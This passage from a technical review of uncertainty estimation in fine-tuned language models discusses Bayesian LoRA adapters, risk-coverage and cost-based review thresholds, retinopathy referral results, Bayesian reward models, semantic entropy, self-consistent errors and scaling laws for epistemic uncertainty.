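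Training is a smaller burden, since a typical run takes 5 to 20 minutes for one seed, though an ensemble needs ten runs. The extra training sometimes helped with the largest text model. On Winogrande with 2,558 examples, the ensemble had the best NLL of all nine methods, 0.360, followed by ScalaBL with 0.391 and BLoB with 0.416. Temperature scaling had 0.491.

### Comparisons outside the benchmark

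Few people have compared Bayesian adapters without proposing one of their own in the same paper. Jantre, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation of Large Language Models for Protein-Protein Interaction Analysis*, fine-tuned two language models to judge whether two proteins interact in a given disease. They compared a single LoRA adapter, an ensemble of three and the Laplace approximation. (Jantre also worked on C-LoRA, which is not in this comparison.)

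On 11,762 protein pairs related to neurodegenerative disease, the ensemble was the most accurate with both LLaMA-3 and BioMedGPT, a model for biomedical text. The Laplace approximation had the lowest ECE with both. On 10,262 pairs related to metabolic disorders, the ensemble was again the most accurate with both models, but it had the lowest ECE only with LLaMA-3. Laplace had the lowest with BioMedGPT. The Laplace approximation did better here than in much of the benchmark. The neurodegenerative pairs involve only 820 proteins, so each protein appears in about 29 pairs on average. Unless Jantre and colleagues kept some proteins out of training, the test pairs mostly combine proteins that also appear in the training pairs. They didn't include temperature scaling, which would have been the natural comparison on test data so similar to the training data.

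*Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026), the DALorRA paper, also omits temperature scaling from its eight baselines, which include the Laplace approximation, BLoB, TFB and C-LoRA. Lin and colleagues did include it, and their results are more favorable to the Bayesian methods than the benchmark's. On average across their six datasets, temperature scaling lowered ECE from 18.0% to 6.4%, while Laplace, the best Bayesian method, lowered it to 4.8%, so temperature scaling achieved nearly nine tenths of Laplace's improvement.

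Shared code may make such omissions rarer. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a new sampler and takes its baselines from the benchmark's implementations of nine methods. The sampler's developers still ran the comparison themselves, but they didn't have to write the code for the baselines.

### What multiple choice leaves out

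Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with two to four possible answers, one of which is always correct. Several of the benchmark's prompts call for only the letter of the answer. The model cannot work through a problem in writing or reject all the answers, and a few probabilities represent all its uncertainty.

Uncertainty is harder to measure in free text than in multiple-choice answers, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and "It is Paris" a probability of 0.45, the entropy over wordings is high even though the model is almost certain of the city. A long answer may get nine facts right and one wrong, and a single score wouldn't show which fact to check. Good calibration on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence of good calibration on free text.

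The benchmark also leaves out some methods that require less computation, such as asking the same model a question several times to see how often its answers agree, or asking the model to state its own confidence. Samplawski and colleagues say these methods are often effective and note that an existing benchmark for language models covers methods of this kind but not Bayesian ones. Users who can run ten passes per question therefore have no comparison to help them choose between ten sampled adapters and ten answers from one adapter.

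## Using uncertainty to flag unreliable outputs

In selective prediction, a system answers when its uncertainty score is low, and abstains or asks a person to review the case when the score is high. This works only if wrong answers tend to get higher scores than right ones, which most tests of Bayesian adapters do not measure.

### From a score to a decision

For a question with a fixed set of answers, the simplest uncertainty score is one minus the probability of the most likely answer. Predictive entropy also reflects how the remaining probability spreads over the other answers. The mutual information between the answer and the weights measures how much the sampled networks disagree.

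With two possible answers, the highest probability and the entropy always rank questions in the same order, but mutual information may rank them differently. When every sampled network gives both answers 50%, the mutual information is zero, yet the model will be wrong about half the time on such questions, so someone who wants to catch errors should flag them. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) uses the entropy of the averaged prediction because noisy data and gaps in the model's knowledge can both lead to mistakes.

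The threshold should come from labelled examples not used in training. An engineer sorts them by score, calculates the error rate below each possible threshold, and picks a threshold that meets a target for accuracy or reviewer workload. New questions that score above it then go to review.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. The system flags the 200 answers with the highest uncertainty scores, and 120 of these are errors. The other 800 answers contain 80 errors, so their error rate is 10%, half the original 20%. Flagging 200 answers at random would have caught about 40 errors and left the rate at about 20%, while a perfect uncertainty score would have caught all 200 errors.

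Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers without review, here 80%. Risk is the error rate among those answers, here 10%. A risk-coverage curve plots the risk at every level of coverage. Risk equals the ordinary error rate at full coverage, and it falls as the system answers fewer questions if the score is useful. The idea is decades old, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on the trade-off between errors and rejections.

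AUROC summarises the ranking in one number that does not depend on a threshold. For error detection, it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. In the example, the system flagged 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. If the score had only these two levels, the wrong answer would score higher in 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of pairs and tie in 42%, giving an AUROC of 0.54 + 0.42/2 = 0.75.

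Flags are less useful when errors are rare, even though AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, a system with the same detection rates would flag 6 wrong answers and 99 correct ones. Reviewers would find a mistake in about one of every seventeen flagged answers, and might stop looking carefully.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that an answer is wrong, C the cost of letting an error through and R the cost of a review. Answering without review has an expected cost of pC. If the reviewer always finds the error, reviewing costs R, so a review is worthwhile when

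pC > R, or equivalently p > R/C.

If an error costs $200 and a review costs $10, the system should send for review any answer with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. In the example above, reviewing the 200 flagged answers costs $2,000 and prevents errors worth $24,000. The unflagged answers still have an error rate of 10%, so reviewing all of them would cost $8,000 and save $16,000. Reviewing only those with a risk above 5% would be better still.

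If reviewers miss a fraction m of the errors, the expected cost of a review is R + mpC, and the rule becomes p > R / [C(1 − m)]. With m = 0.2, the threshold rises from 5% to 6.25%. When no reviewer is available and the system abstains, R is the cost of leaving the question unanswered.

This rule needs calibrated probabilities. An overconfident model might put the risk of error at 1% when it is really 10%, and the system would skip a review that was worth doing. A clinic with time for 200 reviews doesn't need calibration, because it only needs to know which 200 cases are the most uncertain.

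### Calibration and ranking

With two possible answers, the model's confidence after temperature scaling is

1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)),

where g is the gap between the two scores. Dividing every gap by T leaves the order of the questions unchanged, and with it the risk-coverage curve and the AUROC. Temperature scaling can still improve decisions that use the cost rule. With a gap of 4.6, the stated risk of error is 1% at T = 1 and 9% at T = 2, which moves the answer from one side of the 5% threshold to the other.

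Averaging over a posterior can change how answers rank by confidence. Suppose a trained adapter gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.95 on question A and 0.88 on question B. Three sampled adapters give that answer 0.99, 0.95 and 0.30 on question A, and 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86 on question B. The averages are 0.75 and 0.88, so A is now the less certain answer. A clinic that can review only one answer would now review A instead of B. Averaging helps if disagreement among the sampled adapters indicates errors. Otherwise, it makes the ranking worse, which temperature scaling can't do here.

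With more than two possible answers, temperature scaling can also change how questions rank by confidence. Suppose one question has a single serious alternative, scoring 2 points below the top answer, and another has three alternatives, each scoring 3.5 points below. At T = 1, the top answers have probabilities of 0.88 and 0.92, respectively. At T = 2, these fall to 0.73 and 0.66, because the three weaker alternatives together gain more probability than the single stronger one.

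Two-answer datasets such as Winogrande and BoolQ would therefore be well suited to testing what a posterior adds, because any difference in AUROC between a Bayesian adapter and a temperature-scaled one would have to come from the adapter itself, not from a general change in confidence.

### Referring eye scans to a doctor

Band and colleagues directly tested ranking by uncertainty on a medical task that predates Bayesian adapters. They trained image classifiers on 35,126 retinal photographs from the United States to detect diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The classifiers had to decide whether the disease was at least moderate, the level at which guidelines recommend seeing an eye specialist. They then removed the most uncertain images, as if referring them to a doctor, and measured accuracy on the rest.

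They tested on another 42,670 American images and on 2,929 images from India, where the patients and cameras were different. The share of errors caught in the table is calculated from the published accuracies before and after referral. Referring a random half of the images would catch 50% of the errors.

| Method | US accuracy, no referral | US accuracy, half referred | US errors caught | India accuracy, no referral | India accuracy, half referred | India errors caught |
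|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88.6% | 95.9% | 82% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 55% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 85.7% | 94.5% | 81% | 84.1% | 92.1% | 75% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9% | 97.4% | 86% | 86.8% | 88.1% | 55% |
| Deep ensemble of three | 90.3% | 97.2% | 86% | 87.5% | 92.4% | 70% |

Monte Carlo dropout left fewer errors than the ordinary network on the American images, mostly because it made fewer to begin with. Its ranking caught 86% of its errors, only slightly more than the ordinary network's 82%. Mean-field inference was the least accurate of the four and ranked its errors no better than the ordinary network.

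Much of this pattern reversed on the Indian images. Monte Carlo dropout and the ordinary network did hardly better than random referral, while mean-field inference flagged three quarters of its own errors. After referring the 70% of images it was least certain about, the ordinary network had an accuracy of 85.4% on the remaining 30%, slightly lower than on the full set.

Band and colleagues conclude that most methods failed on the Indian images. They base this mainly on AUROC, used differently here to measure how well the classifier separates diseased from healthy eyes among the images it keeps. With 70% of images referred, AUROC fell from 92.2% to 55.4% for the ordinary network and from 94.2% to 67.4% for the ensemble, but rose from 91.4% to 93.0% for mean-field inference. The ensemble's accuracy, however, improved from 87.5% to 90.1% at the same referral rate. The two measures can diverge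 when few diseased or few healthy eyes remain, because a handful of confident mistakes among those eyes lowers AUROC a lot but accuracy only a little.

A second test used only severe cases, which the classifiers hadn't seen in training. Monte Carlo dropout reached 100% accuracy after referring about half the images, whereas the ordinary network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more. Other variational methods did worse than the ordinary network. Since every eye in this test was diseased, a classifier that always answered "diseased" would have scored 100%, so the test is of little use for judging false alarms.

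The benchmark refers a fixed share of each test set to doctors. A working clinic would more likely set an uncertainty threshold using familiar images and keep it. If a new camera then made the classifier more confident on every image, fewer scans would exceed the threshold and doctors would see fewer of the errors, even if the uncertainty scores ranked the scans as well as before.

### Adapter posteriors and reward scores

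Comparable results for Bayesian adapters are scarce. Samplawski and colleagues say the usual way of testing them comes from the first paper on Laplace approximations for adapters, which measured accuracy, expected calibration error (ECE) and negative log-likelihood (NLL). *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* uses the same three measures for its main results. NLL depends partly on ranking, but it also depends on accuracy and calibration, so it doesn't measure ranking separately.

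The cost rule can still fail when a model is poorly calibrated on new subjects. In that paper's tests with an 8-billion-weight Llama model, C-LoRA had an ECE of 6.5% on OpenBookQA, the dataset it was trained on, and 30.3% on physics questions, where its accuracy was 40.4%. If nearly all of that calibration error on physics was overconfidence, its average confidence there was about 70%. A risk threshold chosen on OpenBookQA would let through far more wrong physics answers than intended, though the answers with the highest uncertainty might still be the most likely to be wrong.

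Adapter uncertainty has had a more direct test in reward models, which score a language model's responses by how much people would like them. Developers train a reward model on pairs of responses in which one is preferred, usually with the formula

P(response 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest reward. Increasing n also gives the system more chances to find a bad response that the reward model overrates. Developers call this reward over-optimisation.

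Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, put a Laplace approximation over the reward model's adapter. Each response x then has a mean reward r(x) and a variance v(x). Instead of the mean, they rank responses by one of two penalised rewards:

r(x) − k√v(x) or r(x) − k·v(x),

where k sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one response has a mean reward of 5 and a variance of 4, and another has a mean of 4 and a variance of 0.25. With k = 1 and the standard-deviation penalty, their rewards become 3 and 3.5, so the system returns the response with the lower mean.

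Yang and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion weights in place of human judges. They trained a much smaller reward model, with 70 million weights, on the large model's labels for pairs of responses. A language model with 1.4 billion weights then generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. As n grew, the small model's score for the selected response kept rising, but the large model's score eventually fell. Penalising uncertainty reduced this problem considerably. An ensemble of small reward models also did much better than a single one, and adding the Laplace penalty to the ensemble helped further.

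This result is useful because the uncertainty changed which response the system chose, and a separate reward model scored the choice. However, that score did not come from people, and the models were small even for 2024. The penalty can also cause the system to reject a good response because it is unusual. Later work has looked for other sources of reward uncertainty. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) infers a distribution over rewards from a few examples in the prompt.

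### Uncertainty about words and about meaning

Uncertainty is harder to measure for free text than for a reward model, which returns one number per response, or a multiple-choice question, which has a few possible answers. For free text, the predictive entropy is a sum over every text the model could write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens, so one can only estimate the sum from samples.

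Even an exact entropy value would measure variation in wording rather than in meaning. Suppose a model answers "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" ten times. It writes "George Eliot" four times, "It was George Eliot" three times, "Mary Ann Evans" twice and "Jane Austen" once. The entropy over these four wordings is 1.85 bits. But Mary Ann Evans was George Eliot's real name, so nine of the ten answers mean the same thing, and the entropy over the two meanings is 0.47 bits.

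Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, is this entropy over meanings. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false output, describes the procedure. The language model first writes several answers. A separate model then checks each pair for entailment, meaning that if one statement is true the other must be too. Two answers go in the same group only if each entails the other. The total probability of the answers in group c is p_c, and the score is −Σ p_c log p_c. According to *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), semantic entropy predicts accuracy on question answering better than scores based on tokens.

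The grouping can be wrong. If the entailment model treats Evans and Eliot as different people, it makes three groups instead of two, and the entropy rises to 1.16 bits. The method also takes a lot of computation because each score requires several complete answers. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of answers.

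For a mathematics problem, one can measure uncertainty by counting the final answers instead of comparing whole texts. If a model solves a problem three times and gets 3, 3 and 4, the entropy of its answers is 0.92 bits. Differences in the written reasoning don't affect this score.

Asking the model how confident it is takes far less computation, but *U-Space* (2026) warns that models often overstate their confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that changing the prompt doesn't reliably fix this, but that training the model to state its confidence accurately can help, as can combining stated confidence with repeated sampling. A related method, P(True), shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of the word "True" as the score.

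### Sampling weights or sampling answers

Repeated answers from one network show how widely its predictions vary. Sampling the weights adds variation between networks. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this added variation helps to find errors. Llama-2-7B-chat wrote ten solutions to each of 1,319 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, and the score for each problem was the entropy of its ten final answers.

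Liu and colleagues imitated sampling from a posterior by adding random numbers between 0 and 0.07 to the internal values in the network's upper layers, which has approximately the same effect as changing some of its weights. Adding this noise to ordinary sampling raised the AUROC for detecting a wrong majority answer from 71.6% to 76.1%, while accuracy stayed about the same, at 24%. Both versions used ten solutions, so the gain didn't come from running the model more often. When the noise was the only source of randomness, the entropy scores had a correlation of 0.58 with those from ordinary sampling, which suggests that the two sources of variation provide partly different information.

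Liu and colleagues describe the noise as an approximation to a posterior, but nobody fitted its width to data the way BLoB or a Laplace approximation would. Adding the noise is closer to testing how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the network. This comparison kept the sampling temperature fixed at 0.5, so it doesn't show whether a higher temperature would have produced some of the same gain.

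Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) sample weights differently in *TokUR*. The model writes one solution with its normal weights. At each token, they add low-rank noise to some of the attention matrices several times and compare the resulting predictions. They calculate the total entropy, the average entropy of the individual predictions and the disagreement between them, and sum each over the solution. The noise is low-rank, like an adapter, but it is again added to the pretrained weights rather than drawn from a posterior learned in fine-tuning.

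The table gives their AUROC for detecting wrong solutions by an 8-billion-weight Llama model. MATH500 contains harder problems than GSM8K. Self-Certainty and DeepConf are scores calculated from the token probabilities of a single network.

| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled weights, total entropy | 82.5% | 81.0% |
| Sampled weights, average entropy | 82.4% | 81.0% |
| Sampled weights, disagreement | 82.9% | 78.3% |
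| Self-Certainty | 76.4% | 80.6% |
| DeepConf | 71.9% | 83.3% |
| Semantic entropy | 62.9% | 55.6% |
| P(True) | 33.4% | 41.9% |

On MATH500, the model solved 48.6% of the problems. Among the half of its solutions with the lowest total entropy, 74.0% were right, compared with 69.1% of the half selected using Self-Certainty. On GSM8K, DeepConf did better than any of the scores computed by sampling weights. P(True) was worse than chance on both datasets, meaning that it tended to be higher for wrong solutions than for right ones.

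The average entropy did about as well as the disagreement, though it measures only the uncertainty within each perturbed network, not the differences between networks. On a test of factual accuracy in longer texts, keeping the half of the texts with the lowest average entropy raised precision from 52.4% to 61.5%, but keeping the half with the least disagreement lowered it to 45.3%. The good results on mathematics are therefore weak evidence that epistemic uncertainty is what identifies the errors.

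Solution length may explain part of these results. Because the score sums uncertainty over tokens, a 400-token solution scores twice as high as a 200-token solution with the same average uncertainty per token. Models tend to write more on hard problems, which they also get wrong more often. The main comparison has no baseline that uses length alone.

Semantic entropy's poor results are also easy to explain, since Zhang and colleagues say that it was designed for short answers and isn't directly comparable. Two correct solutions that take different routes need not entail each other, so the method may count them as different meanings. Counting final answers would have been a stronger version of the repeated-answer method for these problems, but the baselines don't include it.

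### Errors that every sample shares

These scores are all poor at flagging a wrong answer that the model gives every time. Suppose every sampled network gives the same wrong answer a probability of 0.98. The average is also 0.98, the entropy is 0.14 bits and the mutual information is zero. Sampled answers will nearly always agree, so their semantic entropy will be close to zero. Drawing more samples would measure this agreement more precisely, but it would not reveal the error.

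Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied such errors in four language models. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's most likely answer. They then measured how well several methods separated right answers from self-consistent errors, and right answers from the remaining errors. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions:

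| Method | Other errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the model's internal values | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy fails here almost directly because of how it is defined. A self-consistent error has an entropy of about zero, the lowest possible value, so it can at best tie with a right answer. If 92% of the right answers also had zero entropy, the AUROC would be half of 92%, or 0.46. The experiment is more informative about the other methods, which don't depend on repeated answers but also got worse.

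Larger models may not solve the problem. Tan and colleagues compared models of different sizes and found that larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Self-consistent errors, which disagreement can't reveal, would then make up a growing share of the remaining mistakes.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found a similar result for answers that a model gave with at least 95% confidence. Agreement between repeated answers separated right from wrong with an AUROC of about 0.51, hardly better than chance. The best score, based on the entropy in the model's final layer, reached an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.73. Abstaining on the most uncertain fifth of these answers raised accuracy on the rest by only 3.1 to 5.5 percentage points.

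Neither study tested a fitted posterior over adapter weights. In principle, adapters sampled from one could disagree about an answer that a single adapter repeats every time, if the fine-tuning data left that answer undetermined. They are less likely to disagree when the error comes from pretraining, because they all share the frozen weights. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work that found a similar weakness in ensembles of reward models, where all the members overrated the same responses. Anyone with a Bayesian adapter could test this by splitting the adapter's errors as Tan and colleagues did and measuring the AUROC of its mutual information on each part.

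A different model can catch some of these errors because it often makes different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore passed each answer to a second model and trained a small classifier, or probe, on that model's internal values. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B itself detected self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a probe on a 3-billion-weight model from the same family raised this to 0.836, and adding one on Llama-3.1-70B raised it to 0.879. The probes need labelled examples of right and wrong answers, and they usually did worse when trained on one dataset and tested on the other.

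## Whether uncertainty over weights remains useful in large models

Sampled networks can reveal an error only if they disagree about it, and Tan and colleagues found that larger language models make fewer errors of that kind. Scaling up may also reduce disagreement in other ways. Developers train large models on more data, which should narrow the posterior. They also build wider networks, which may agree with one another even about things none of them has learned. If little disagreement remains, a user learns hardly more from running ten sampled networks than from running one.

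### How uncertainty falls as data accumulate

For simple models, theory gives the rate at which epistemic uncertainty falls. In linear regression, the output is a weighted sum of the input's features plus random noise. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, show that after N training examples the epistemic part of the predictive entropy is approximately

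φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ / (2N),

where φ holds the features of the test input and Σ is the covariance of the features in the training data. Suppose there is one feature, with mean 0 and variance 1. For a test input with the value 1, the epistemic uncertainty is 0.005 after 100 examples and 0.0005 after 1,000 (in nats, the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). An input with the value 3 has nine times as much.

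Rosso and colleagues then looked for a similar law in deep networks,

uncertainty ∝ N^γ,

where γ is the slope of a straight line on logarithmic axes. Linear regression has γ = −1, so doubling the data halves the uncertainty. If γ were −0.25, halving it would take sixteen times as much data. They measured total, aleatoric and epistemic entropy, each averaged over a fixed test set.

Most of the experiments used image classifiers. Rosso and colleagues trained several kinds of classifier on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and on subsets of a collection of about 1.2 million small photographs. They estimated uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference, ensembles of five and ten networks, and samplers that treat only the first one or two layers as random. They report power laws throughout, including for networks trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested on corrupted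 ones.

Four subsets between 25% and 100% span only a factor of four in training set size, and many smooth curves look straight over such a short range. The strongest evidence comes from a toy problem, separating two interlocking half-moons of points. Rosso and colleagues applied Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to it with 100 to 1,000,000 training examples, and a line fitted to the smaller sets predicted the epistemic uncertainty for the larger ones well.

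Rosso and colleagues say that the exponents vary unpredictably with design choices, and sometimes even the direction of the trend reversed. When they trained ResNets with an optimiser that favours flat regions of the loss, epistemic uncertainty under dropout rose with more data. Aleatoric uncertainty fell in several experiments, although more data of the same kind shouldn't reduce it. The two parts of the entropy therefore don't separate cleanly in practice.

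The theory doesn't yet explain these exponents. Rosso and colleagues point to singular learning theory, which covers models where different weights can produce the same function. It predicts that the expected excess loss after n examples is about λ/n, where λ acts as an effective number of parameters. In a simple model with ten weights, λ is 5, so the excess after 1,000 examples is about 0.005. Rosso and colleagues link this prediction to uncertainty only for linear models and call the extension to deep networks speculative.

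They also believe theirs is the first study of scaling laws for any form of uncertainty. This is doubtful, because *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks*, by Elsharkawy, Kahn and Hooberman, reports scaling laws for a closely related quantity, the mean and spread of the test loss across random initializations.

Rosso and colleagues conclude that even large datasets typically leave some epistemic uncertainty, which answers the objection that Bayesian methods are pointless when data are plentiful. But they measured the average uncertainty, which can fall without changing how questions rank. If more data halved every question's uncertainty score, the ranking would stay the same, and someone reviewing the hundred most uncertain answers would still review the same hundred.

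### A fine-tuned language model with flat uncertainty

The only experiment with a Bayesian adapter gave a different result. Rosso and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion weights, to judge whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing and to answer the ARC science questions. They put a Laplace approximation over its LoRA adapter and found that the uncertainty stayed the same however much of the data they used.

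They attribute this to pretraining, which used so much text that a comparatively small fine-tuning set hardly changes the model's uncertainty. A tiny GPT-2 model they trained from scratch on addition modulo 97 did become less uncertain with more examples, though the pattern was clear only after very long training.

The Laplace approximation could also produce a flat line. The precision of its Gaussian (one divided by the variance) is the sum of contributions from the prior and from each training example. Suppose that in some direction the prior contributes 100 and each example 0.001. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples raises the precision from 101 to 110, so the variance falls by only 8%. For a question with two answers, an example's contribution is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for one of them. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so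 when a model already answers confidently, each example does little to reduce the uncertainty over its adapter's weights.

Confidence hides uncertainty in the output as well. For two answers, Rosso and colleagues give the approximation

variance of the probability ≈ [p(1 − p)]² × variance of the score.

The same variance in the score therefore produces about 640 times less variance in the probability at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. A flat line could mean that the fine-tuning data add nothing, that the prior dominates, or that the softmax has made the differences too small to see. Repeating the experiment with several prior widths, and measuring the scores as well as the probabilities, would help distinguish these explanations.

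### When bigger networks agree

Model size affects epistemic uncertainty less consistently than the amount of data does. Rosso and colleagues compared ResNets with 11.7 to 60.2 million weights and found that epistemic uncertainty rose with size when they used variational inference, but not when they used dropout. In vision transformers with dropout, it fell as a power law with exponents smaller than 0.2 in magnitude, so doubling the number of weights lowered it by less than 13%. These results don't show that epistemic uncertainty generally collapses as models grow, and they come from networks far smaller than a language model.

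*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) offers a reason why bigger networks might disagree less without having learned more. Suppose an engineer trains many networks from different random starts, divides them into groups of M, and averages the predictions within each group. As M grows, each group's average approaches the average over all the networks that training could produce. The groups' predictions therefore converge, and the mutual information between the answer and the choice of group goes to zero.

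The disagreement between individual networks hasn't gone away. It has moved inside the groups:

I(Y; network) = I(Y; group) + I(Y; network | group).

In the earlier example, half the networks predict (0.9, 0.1) and half predict (0.1, 0.9). If the groups are random, the disagreement divides as follows.

| Networks per group | Disagreement between groups | Disagreement within groups |
|---|---|---|
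| 1 | 0.531 bits | 0 bits |
| 4 | 0.126 bits | 0.405 bits |
| 16 | 0.029 bits | 0.502 bits |
| 64 | 0.007 bits | 0.524 bits |

With 64 networks per group, someone who sees only the groups' outputs would conclude that nearly all the uncertainty is aleatoric, although grouping the networks has added no information. The average over all the groups is still (0.5, 0.5), with a total entropy of 1 bit. The collapse here misleads someone who uses mutual information to choose which inputs to label, but not someone who uses total entropy to flag doubtful answers.

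Kirsch hypothesizes that a single wide network behaves like one of these groups. Its parts may learn somewhat different functions, which its layers then average. If so, an ensemble of wide networks is an ensemble of ensembles, and its members will agree too much. Total entropy may also be unreliable, because averaging inside a network happens before the softmax. Averaging scores can produce a confident prediction that hides disagreement, as with the adapter ensembles that Wang and colleagues tested.

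### What Kirsch's experiments establish

Some of the experiments group whole networks explicitly. In a toy regression with four training points, Kirsch built ten sub-ensembles, and epistemic uncertainty vanished as he increased their size from 1 to 64 networks. He also trained 24 ResNet-50 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and combined them into groups of different sizes. On photographs of house numbers, which the classifiers hadn't been trained on, the mutual information collapsed as the groups grew, and the AUROC for telling these photographs from CIFAR-10 images fell slowly. These results confirm the derivation but don't show that averaging happens inside one network.

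Kirsch tested the hypothesis about single networks by training fully connected networks of different widths on handwritten digits. Wider networks disagreed less, while their accuracy stayed about the same. They also disagreed less on unfamiliar data, so better knowledge of the digits is an unlikely explanation. Although the uncertainty scores became smaller with width, they distinguished digits from pictures of clothing slightly better, as measured by AUROC. A fixed threshold would flag too few images after a switch to a wider network, but setting a new threshold for each network would avoid this problem.

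Kirsch also split trained networks into varied sub-models and reports that this recovers epistemic uncertainty in both small networks and large image classifiers. The method could be useful whatever causes the collapse. The result is weaker evidence for the cause, because a large network may contain differing sub-models without normally averaging them. Kirsch accepts that other explanations could fit his results.

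Kirsch also draws a parallel with the theory of infinitely wide networks, though he calls the connection speculative. Under certain conditions on the starting weights and the step size, such networks all learn the same function, so the members of an ensemble don't disagree. With ordinary random starting weights, however, an infinitely wide network begins as a random function, and some of that randomness can remain after training where the data don't constrain the function. Elsharkawy and colleagues calculate how much the test loss of infinitely wide networks varies across random starts. This variation would be zero if every start led to the same function.

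The experiments are therefore good evidence that width can reduce disagreement in fully connected networks and image models, but they don't establish this for language models. A direct test would need several language models at each of several sizes, all pretrained on the same text from different random starts, which would take an enormous amount of computing. Comparing adapters instead wouldn't work because they share the frozen weights, and the spread produced by a method such as BLoB also depends on its prior and training objective.

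### Bayesian consistency in the prompt

A language model can also learn from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Some researchers interpret this in-context learning as approximate Bayesian inference. If they are right, a user could measure epistemic uncertainty in an ordinary model just by having it continue a sequence of data.

Suppose a model has seen some tosses of a coin and generates thousands more, feeding each one back into its prompt. If it updates like a Bayesian with a Beta(3, 2) distribution over the probability of heads, the share of heads settles at a different value each time the user repeats the procedure. These values average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2. With ten times the evidence, a Beta(30, 20) distribution, the average is the same but the standard deviation falls to 0.07. The spread measures how uncertain the model still is about the probability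 of heads. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, call the distribution of these long-run shares the martingale posterior.

The procedure is valid only if the model's own output doesn't push its predictions in one direction on average. Formally, after n observations, the model must give each possible value z the same probability for the next item as for any later one:

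p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ).

This martingale property is the rule that Pituk and colleagues tested in Bayesian neural networks.

Falck and colleagues illustrate the danger of breaking this rule with a headache drug trial of 100 patients. After 50 patients, a company wants to decide whether to stop early, so it has a language model fill in the missing results many times and counts how often the drug comes out ahead. If the model's predictions drift as it adds patients, the decision will depend partly on evidence that the model made up. The predictions may also depend on which missing patient the model fills in first, although the order is irrelevant in such a trial.

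Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on artificial data generated by a known process. The martingale property held over short continuations, but longer ones drifted in a way that violated it. The models' uncertainty also didn't shrink with more observations as a Bayesian model's would. They conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

That conclusion applies to data whose order doesn't matter. Any model that predicts one item at a time defines a consistent probability for every whole sequence, so its predictions can drift without contradicting one another. A model trained on human text may reasonably assign some probability to a pattern in a list of zeros and ones, so it could be Bayesian about sequences in general and still fail the test. But it would be a poor tool for the drug trial, where the company knows that the order is irrelevant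 and needs predictions that don't depend on it.

The tested models are now several generations old, and later work has produced mixed evidence. In a May 2026 position paper, Papamarkou and colleagues cite work in which changes to the prompt partly reduced the violations, and other work that trained language models to update their beliefs more coherently. They also cite evidence that transformers trained on simulated data can closely match exact Bayesian answers. Transformers therefore seem able to do Bayesian updating, but pretraining on ordinary text doesn't guarantee it. None of this work tests a posterior over weights, which could be useful even if the model handles examples in its prompt badly.

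### The case for Bayesian large models

In their 2024 position paper, Papamarkou and colleagues argued that deep learning research had concentrated on accuracy in tasks with large image and text datasets. They called for more attention to problems where data are scarce or arrive over time, such as active learning, continual learning and scientific measurement. In these problems, a single set of weights discards most information about what the model hasn't learned. Pretraining doesn't remove these problems, because a hospital or laboratory that fine-tunes a pretrained model may have only a few hundred labelled examples.

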